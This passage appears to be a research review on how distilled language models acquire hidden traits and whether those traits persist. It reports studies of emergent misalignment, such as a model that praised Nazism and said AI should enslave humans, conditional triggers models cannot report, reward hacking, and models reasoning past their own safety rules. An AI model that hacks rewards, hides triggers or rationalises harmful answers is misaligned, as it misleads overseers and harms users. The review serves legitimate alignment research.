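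For an anonymised function or city, the obvious vector to try is the activations for the real name minus those for the code name. Adding it works well in early layers. But the vectors that training found for the functions had very low cosine similarity with the obvious ones, and training again with a different seed produced yet another vector. Many vectors can evidently have the same effect, so a distilled student whose activations don't move along the expected vector may have acquired the trait through a different one. A match between students and their teachers' vectors, like the one Blank and colleagues measured, is therefore more informative than the absence of a match.

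A fixed vector can produce a conditional rule, as it did in the steered teacher that answered in French only after female names. Wang and colleagues found the same in a task where the model had to choose the risky option if a trigger appeared in the prompt and the safe one otherwise. They trained a vector and added it to the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger, and the model then chose correctly on almost all new prompts of the same kind. They suggest that the vector changes what the last token attends to earlier in the text, so that it picks up information favouring risk only when the trigger is there. Restoring the original attention queries in every layer removed the effect, as this explanation predicts. The same mechanism might explain the French rule.

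The models couldn't report the trigger, though. When asked about it, models with an adapter on every layer, an adapter on one layer or a trained vector all did worse than the untrained model. *Tell me about yourself* had reported better results on this test. Because a model can follow a conditional rule almost perfectly without being able to describe it, a distilled student's denial that it has a trigger is weak evidence that it has none.

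### Whether self-report is separate evidence

If one vector changes both a model's choices and its self-description, the two aren't independent evidence, so the self-description adds little to what the choices already show. Bozoukov and colleagues found that a single vector could reproduce the self-reports in each of their tasks, and that the vectors for risky choices and insecure code were nearly perpendicular. This counts against a general ability to report on oneself and fits better with a separate vector pushing the model towards each topic.

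*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* interprets the vector result the opposite way, as a sign that the model examines its own internal state. The best support it cites is an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, in which models learned to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for different attributes. The models could then report those weights accurately without seeing their own choices. A push towards a concept such as risk wouldn't give a model a set of arbitrary weights, so these reports are better evidence of self-knowledge than a model calling itself bold.

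Researchers also disagree about how much models know about themselves in general. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that models trained to predict their own hypothetical behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same data. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models to predict how often they would do things such as give in to pushback or break a policy. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" gave a similar 0.28. The models' answers mostly reflected general beliefs about AI assistants.

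This is less of a problem when researchers compare a student with a control student. Both start with the same general beliefs, so a difference in their self-reports must come from the training data. But asking about AI assistants in general is still a useful check. If an owl student attributes a love of owls to AI assistants in general as often as to itself, its answer isn't really a self-description.

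For traits such as cheating, self-report may also hide a difference between the student and the control. Blandfort and Pawar found that models' estimates of harmful behaviour were about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. In some tests, the models denied almost all harmful behaviour, so a student that cheats and a control that doesn't could both report that they never cheat.

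Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four open-weight models to test how their questionnaire answers relate to their choices in two gambling games. In one game, the player turns over cards for points and risks a loss with each card. In the other, the player pumps up a balloon that may burst. Vectors built from descriptions of risk-loving people or personality types changed the questionnaire answers more than random vectors did in 31 of 40 comparisons, but changed the gambling more than random vectors did in none of another 40. Vectors built from the models' own choices in the games had large effects on gambling in all 16 comparisons, but only weak, inconsistent effects on the questionnaire answers.

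Kocielnik and colleagues could make a model report more caution while gambling more, or the reverse, by adding one vector of each kind with opposite signs. This worked in 69–89% of attempts, depending on the model. They conclude that agreement between a model's words and actions is weak evidence that both come from one disposition.

That seems to conflict with the earlier finding that a vector trained on risky choices also changes self-description. The training data may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues used choices described in words across many scenarios, where the right answers share little besides the concept of risk. Vectors built from one card game may instead capture a tendency to turn over more cards, and they kept only 7% of their effect in the other game.

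A self-report is more informative if it includes details that a tendency to mention the topic couldn't produce. Researchers could give a teacher an arbitrary rule, such as preferring owls in stories set in winter and foxes in all others, and then ask its students when they prefer owls. If a student named winter, and students of a teacher with the opposite rule named the other seasons, the first student would have reported something about its own rule. The failed trigger reports suggest this test would be hard to pass.

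### Narrow training with broad effects

Emergent misalignment is the most studied case of a model changing far beyond its training data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The fine-tuned model praised Nazi ideology, said that AI should enslave humans and gave dangerous advice. It gave misaligned answers to selected open-ended questions 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. For GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

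One control especially relevant to surface imitation is a model trained on the same insecure code, but with requests that explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. That model didn't become broadly misaligned. Both models learned to write the same flawed programs, so the programs alone can't explain the difference. Betley and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the intention the answers seem to express. Models trained on secure code or trained to comply with harmful requests didn't become broadly misaligned either.

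Almost all of this is fine-tuning on ready-made data, but the same article includes a distillation experiment. A model told to be "evil and misaligned" continued number lists, and GPT-4o was then trained on those lists without the instruction. It became misaligned, most strongly when the test questions had the same format as the training prompts. GPT-4o trained on lists from a neutral or helpful teacher showed almost no misalignment. However, the evil teacher's lists often contained numbers such as 666 and 911, so the numbers' meanings may have carried the trait. Cloud and colleagues later transmitted misalignment through lists without such numbers.

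It is still unclear why narrow training has such broad effects. A model could fit the training data with a narrow solution, such as writing insecure code but otherwise behaving well, or a general one, such as being harmful everywhere. According to the forum post *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, Soligo and colleagues found that the general solution consistently reached a lower loss on narrow harmful data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried various learning schedules to push training towards a narrower solution. None produced a model that was clearly better aligned outside the training domain while fitting the training data just as well.

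If general solutions are easier to learn, a distilled student may also acquire more than its carrier data require. This agrees with Feng and colleagues' proposal that restricted students learn the simplest change that fits. But it isn't inevitable, since the harm-accepting students in Tang and Yen's experiments didn't consistently comply with more harmful requests. Betley and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as diffuse and not directed at a goal, so it is a better model for how a tendency or persona spreads than for how a student acquires a goal.

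Emergent misalignment varies across models and with how it is measured. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell in all four models tested after training on insecure code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) replicates the result in GPT-4o but cites earlier work that found no such effect in Qwen3-32B. Models that were better aligned at the start lost more alignment (a correlation of −0.60), which could mean that some models are more sensitive to any fine-tuning. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that measured rates of misalignment change substantially with the judge and the scoring threshold, and that the usual score doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

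Standard questions can miss the effects of training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained models on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations. The models seemed aligned on standard questions but gave misaligned answers when the system prompt was about coding, and did so more often when they had trained on more insecure code. Tests can also exaggerate an effect. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to remove misalignment almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. Distillation experiments therefore need to test students in the format of the carrier data as well as in ordinary conversation, and to match the length of the two teachers' answers.

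### When both opposite traits have the same effect

A broad change in a model's behaviour may not follow from what its training data imply. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to name favourite teams from the American South and another to name teams from coastal states. Each training set had about 100 short answers, none about politics. Terry expected the model trained on Southern teams to become more conservative and the one trained on coastal teams to become more liberal.

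Both models' political answers changed in mostly the same way. The original model rated its support for the US immigration enforcement agency at 5 on a scale from 0 to 9, while both trained models often rated theirs at 0. Someone who had trained only the coastal model might have taken this for a liberal view learned from sport. Both models also became more supportive of gun rights and of abortion, so neither had moved clearly to the left or right.

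The training answers were all confident opinions, and the original model usually denies having any, so both models may simply have learned to give opinions. They may also have become less coherent. When asked to explain a rating of 1 out of 9 for gay marriage, the Southern model sometimes defended the rating, sometimes said it had meant 9, and sometimes argued for marriage equality. Both models came from ordinary fine-tuning, but a distilled student could have the same problem. The best guard against it is a second student with an opposite teacher, as in Tang and Yen's design.

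### Recovering the teacher's prompt from its data

An owl teacher's number lists do contain information about its prompt. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* shows why. Suppose a model with system prompt $s^*$ writes the data, and we then measure how well the same model predicts those data with some other prompt $s$. The expected loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \mathbb{E}_x\, H\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\big) + \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x, s)\big)$$

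Here $H$ is the entropy of the teacher's replies, which doesn't depend on $s$. The divergence is never negative and is zero when $s = s^*$, so no prompt fits the data better than the teacher's own. Under mild conditions, no other prompt fits equally well. With a limited number of filtered lists, this holds only approximately.

Finding that prompt means searching an enormous space of texts. The method, called SALVE, first uses gradient descent to find 128 artificial token vectors that take the place of a system prompt and help the model predict the lists. It then asks the model to repeat its system prompt, which makes the model put those vectors into words. SALVE builds the text sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predict the data.

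In 18 of 20 runs across cat, dog, eagle and owl teachers, the recovered prompt named the right animal. One prompt described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". The recovered prompts closed about three quarters of the gap in loss between an empty prompt and the teacher's prompt. A model given these prompts named the target animal 88% of the time on average, compared with 4% when given an empty prompt.

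Other search methods found gibberish prompts that fitted the data nearly as well. One method closed over 60% of the same gap, but its prompts made the model name the animal only 9% of the time. A prompt, like a student, can therefore fit most of what is distinctive about the lists without producing the preference.

The method describes the data rather than the student, and it recovered the animal even from lists that barely changed Llama students under the usual training. Those students did acquire the preference when the experimenters added 16 meaningless tokens to their system prompt, or trained only the table that turns tokens into vectors. The lists therefore contained enough information, and the original failures came from how the students learned. But when the experimenters diluted a teacher's lists with unrelated numbers, the method began to identify the animal at about the same point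 as students began to prefer it.

The search worked less well for teachers with a steering vector instead of a prompt, perhaps because a sentence can't express everything a vector does. In about a third of those runs, the search found a text that named the animal but selected a different text. The recovered texts can also include invented details. For example, one prompt recovered from preference data selected to encourage flattery included a warning that the model was "very judgmental about carbs", right after an instruction to say nothing negative about people.

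With the same loss, one could compare a prompt to love owls with a prompt to hate them on the lists themselves, without training a student. If the reference model predicts the lists about equally well with either prompt, the lists contain little information about the teacher's attitude, and a student that claims to love owls probably got the "love" from the wording of the question.

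## Whether the trait survives rewriting, further training and pressure

Later training on other data can probably undo a small bias towards one word quite easily. Undoing a tendency that affects many kinds of choice should take more training, so a trait that lasts is some evidence of a disposition. But a mere habit can also last, as when people say "touch wood" for decades without believing in luck. A real preference can fade, as when a child who loves owls loses interest by fifteen, or it can remain in place while later training masks it.

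### Rewriting the teacher's answers

Rewriting happens before the student trains, so it tests how the trait is passed to the student rather than how well it persists there. Tang and Yen had each of their three untrained student models paraphrase the Qwen3-32B teachers' science and reasoning answers. They kept only questions for which every teacher's rewritten answer was still correct, then trained new students on the rewritten answers.

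In all nine combinations of rewriter and student, students of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm more often than students of the harm-accepting teacher (p < 0.02 each, corrected for multiple tests). The gap depended on the rewriter. For Granite students, it was 23.5 points without rewriting, 22 when Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the answers, 15 when Ministral did and 7 when Granite itself did.

The rewriter also affected the results. Qwen students trained on Ministral's versions avoided harm less often than the untrained Qwen model, whichever teacher had written the original answers. The drop was 10 points for the harm-avoiding teacher's answers and 27 for the harm-accepting teacher's. Ministral was the least cautious of the three models before training, so it may have passed on some of its lower caution.

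Over 90% of the words at divergence tokens still appeared somewhere in Qwen's paraphrases. 63–66% of the words were divergence tokens again, compared with 6–12% of words taken at random from places where the teachers had agreed. The trait could therefore have survived through the teacher's wording as well as through its meaning.

Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, reworded the prompts instead, using written-out solutions to maths problems as the carrier. In many of the experiments, students still acquired preferences for animals. Schrodi and colleagues had found that rewording prompts usually stopped transfer through number lists, so the carrier may matter. Indirect references to the animal may also have leaked through, since the filter removed only explicit mentions.

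### Safety training after distillation

Tang and Yen also tested whether further training would remove the teacher's influence from finished students. They used students of the original teacher and of the harm-accepting one, and tried three kinds of training, each with 5,000 examples. Supervised fine-tuning used answers from a public safety dataset, and generic direct preference optimisation (DPO) used pairs of better and worse answers to the same prompts. Targeted DPO used pairs modelled on ManagerBench, in which the better answer protects people but accepts damage to property. The table gives harm avoidance on ManagerBench itself.

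| Student | Further training | Original teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 45.6% | 31.0% | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Supervised | 3.1% | 3.5% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Generic DPO | 52.1% | 39.3% | 12.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Targeted DPO | 54.0% | 38.9% | 15.0 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | None | 44.7% | 28.1% | 16.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Supervised | 7.6% | 4.1% | 3.5 |
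| Granite-4.1-8B | Generic DPO | 72.5% | 65.5% | 7.0 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Targeted DPO | 62.6% | 55.0% | 7.6 |

Both kinds of DPO made every student more careful. After generic DPO, the two teachers' students still differed significantly in both models (McNemar's test, p < 0.001). This test compares two students on the same scenarios and counts only the scenarios where they chose differently.

In Qwen, DPO seems to have made both students more cautious without much changing the difference between them. The original teacher's student had 1.86 times the other student's odds of avoiding harm before DPO, 1.68 times after the generic version and 1.84 times after the targeted one. In Granite, the ratio fell from 2.07 to about 1.4, so DPO did remove some of the teacher's influence.

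The p-values make the Granite result look firmer than it is, because they account for variation between scenarios but not between training runs. When Tang and Yen retrained their distilled students with new seeds, harm avoidance in the same kind of student shifted by as much as 9 points, which is more than the 7-point gap that remained between the Granite students.

Supervised tuning had the opposite of its intended effect and damaged the students. Harm avoidance fell below 8% in all four, accuracy on unseen science questions dropped by 13 to 27 points, and they complied with at least 60% of HarmBench's harmful requests. The gap between teachers nearly vanished, but this is weak evidence that the trait is gone, because two students that almost always accept harm have little room to differ.

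DPO may also have taught students to avoid things that *look* harmful. In PropensityBench, the same harmful tool has either an alarming name or an innocent one. Generic DPO cut the Granite student's use of the alarmingly named tool from 75% of scenarios to 26%, but cut its use of the innocently named one only from 86% to 71%. The first drop is uncertain, since more than half of that student's scenarios ended unfinished and so counted as safe. If it is real, much of the old tendency remained but was hidden when the tool had an alarming name.

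### Why a trait can fade or last for other reasons

Two preferences that a model learned in the same way can differ in how long they last. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b to follow a short constitution. Its instructions included preferring six cheeses common in America to six European ones, favouring America, and avoiding harm. In one stage, which closely resembled the owl experiment, the model answered questions with the constitution in its prompt, then trained on those answers without the constitution.

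They then used reinforcement learning to reward behaviour the constitution forbade, either cheating on coding tasks or answering harmful requests rephrased as maths problems. The cheese preference mostly survived. The preference for America often eroded, even in runs that still rewarded following the constitution. Neither kind of cheating has anything to do with cheese or patriotism, and it would be odd to conclude that the model had really preferred the cheeses and only imitated the patriotism. (Each version of the constitution had just one training run, so the contrast may not be general.)

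The rule against harm still appeared in the models' reasoning after it had stopped preventing harmful answers. By the end of training, the constitution-trained models gave harmful answers to the maths-style requests about as often as a plain gpt-oss-20b that had received the same rewards. But before 92% of those answers, the constitution-trained models argued in their written reasoning that the rules didn't apply, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The plain model did so before only 34% of its harmful answers. Someone who checked only the final answers would have concluded that the rule was gone.

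Further training can also reverse a trait's effect, even when the training data contains nothing about the trait. Xu (2026), in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, trained one copy of the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for owls and another copy on neutral numbers, then gave both the same eight further updates. Xu tried three sets of updates, designed to shift the effect in different directions. The owl copy ended up favouring "owl" less than the neutral copy after one set, about equally after another, and more after the third (−0.66, +0.01 and +0.66 on a log scale). With ordinary, randomly ordered data, the effect was still negative in 13 of 42 cases.

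The optimiser is part of the explanation, because it stores a running average of past gradients and keeps applying it after the owl data stop. Copying only this average into the neutral run did not change the model's outputs at first, but differences grew as training continued. This effect matters most within one continuous training run, since someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model usually starts with a fresh optimiser.

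Timing also matters during distillation. Yanagisawa and colleagues found that a student's preference could spike and then reverse during training on the biased teacher's data. They also tried a penalty for drifting from the reference model's predictions. Applying it fully in the first pass through the data and then phasing it out reduced the average rise in the animal's probability from 3.3 to 0.85 points in the maths experiments, and the students kept nearly all of their gain in maths. Applying it only in the last pass worked less well. This is consistent with the trait being easier to prevent than to remove, although the penalty acted only on the maths text and not on answers about animals.

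### How quickly a student relearns

A model can retain an ability that its outputs give no sign of. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested for what remained of an ability by measuring how fast it came back.

The researchers trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another, the "oracle", on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's next-token probabilities until almost no difference remained, so that it behaved like a model that had never learned Korean. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to match the oracle. Finally, they trained all three models on Korean text for up to 500 steps, at several learning rates.

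The formerly bilingual model recovered its Korean quickly, while the fresh student learned it about as slowly as the oracle did. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern with multiplication and division, and it held at every learning rate they tried.

In practice nobody has a perfect oracle, so they also used teachers in which standard "unlearning" methods had suppressed the ability. Such a teacher relearns fast because the ability is still in its weights. A fresh student trained on the teacher's outputs copied its behaviour but not the suppressed ability, so it relearned much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the forbidden data.

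Starting weights made the difference, and a compromise method confirms this. It damages the suppressed model's weights $\theta$ before repairing them by distillation:

$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (no damage) towards 1 (nothing left of the old weights). The repaired model relearned more slowly as $\alpha$ increased.

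This is only partly reassuring about distilled traits, because most students in those experiments share their teacher's starting weights. In *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026), a student with the same ancestor as its teacher was trained only on text unrelated to programming, yet it matched the teacher's 51.2% on a coding test. It beat the control students, including one trained on the same replies paired with the wrong prompts, by about 5 points. Shared starting weights may largely determine whether a student picks up what the teacher's outputs don't show.

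The relearning test could be adapted to preferences. Experimenters would train the owl student and a control student until neither favoured owls, then teach both to favour them and count the steps $n$ each needed to reach some fixed rate:

$$\text{savings} = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{owl student}}}{n_{\text{control}}}$$

If the control took 200 steps and the former owl student took 60, the savings would be 70%. The student's speed alone means little, because the reference model already knows about owls and any student might learn quickly. A leftover word bias would also speed up relearning, so the new training should use choices labelled A and B.

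### From implanted facts to preferences

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, built the most thorough tests of whether a model has internalized what it was taught. They implanted facts, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and measured what they call belief depth. Their main method was synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on thousands of made-up articles, textbooks and other documents consistent with the fact. They compared it with persuasive prompts and direct edits to the weights.

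*Generality* means using the fact where it is only indirectly relevant. The model might have to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance costs. The smart-oven task is easy to adapt for a preference. Researchers can ask the student to plan a nature reserve and see whether the plan helps owls. Similar to the bakery rules, they can test whether the student also favours things that help owls, such as nest boxes. But a preference should not raise the student's estimates of owl numbers, because liking owls is no reason to think there are more of them. If those estimates rise, the student has probably undergone a general shift towards owls.

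*Robustness* means that the model keeps affirming the fact when challenged. Slocum and colleagues told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false, asked it to find errors in text that assumed the fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns. Models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept affirming the fact, unless it was one of the most absurd. Prompted models used the fact in tasks but often gave it up when challenged. The usual owl teacher is also a prompted model, so its student might hold the preference more firmly than the teacher does. The same challenges could test this.

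The analogy with belief is weakest here because a debate about cakes works by pointing to other things the model knows, and liking owls conflicts with almost nothing. A shallow preference could therefore survive just because there is no good argument against it. A readiness to cheat conflicts with much of a model's earlier training, so its survival would be stronger evidence of an acquired disposition. Giving way doesn't always show that a preference is shallow, because the challenge may include new facts about what helps owls and not just insistence.

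*Inner representation* means that the model's activations for the implanted fact resemble those for a true one. Slocum and colleagues trained probes on ordinary true and false statements, and the probes mostly classified the implanted facts as true. A stricter probe, trained to separate implanted falsehoods from both real and implanted truths, identified all but the most plausible falsehoods. But the synthetic documents contained unusually many words of surprise, and the probe may have detected these rather than disbelief by the model.

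Researchers have no list of things a model truly likes that could take the place of the true statements. The nearest substitute is the direction that Gilg and colleagues found, which predicts how a model ranks tasks. Researchers could fit such a direction to options the reference model already ranks consistently, then check whether options that help owls score higher in the owl student than in the control.

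As of December 2026, nobody appears to have applied all of these tests to a preference acquired by distillation. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) covers part of the generality test. Its models learned risk aversion through distillation, and their caution about money carried over to other stakes and resources. Prompting could produce the same character in all four models tested, but distilling it was much easier in the Gemma family. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) covers part of the robustness test, using prefills, in which the tester writes the beginning of the model's answer. Across models trained on 64 different sets of traits, those with more coherent sets resisted prefills better (correlation 0.43). An isolated preference, such as a fondness for owls, might be easier to remove than one that fits the rest of a model's character.

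Jose and Stastny (2026) came closest to using the full battery, testing a value implanted through documents. In *Shallow Beliefs*, they trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task's scoring) as acceptable because it helps developers find those flaws. They adapted the generality and robustness tests and had the model judge its own hacked solutions, but didn't probe its activations. The model passed, expressing the new attitude even in debates.

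They then used reinforcement learning to teach the model to hack, and it became broadly misaligned. It scored between 0.37 and 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for hacking models that had never seen the documents (p = 0.008). Learning to hack shouldn't have made the model worse in other ways if it had really come to see hacking as harmless. In the original model, a prompt calling hacking acceptable during training did prevent the broader misalignment. Documents could steer later learning when they created a new link between hacking and a style of moral reasoning, so the failure may be specific to overriding an association the model already had.

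This suggests also testing whether a distilled student's preference affects what it learns next. Experimenters could train an owl student and a control on choices where the option that helps owls is always the cheaper one, then test both on choices where the cheaper option harms owls. If the preference is real, the owl student should be more likely than the control to have learned to help owls rather than to pick the cheaper option.
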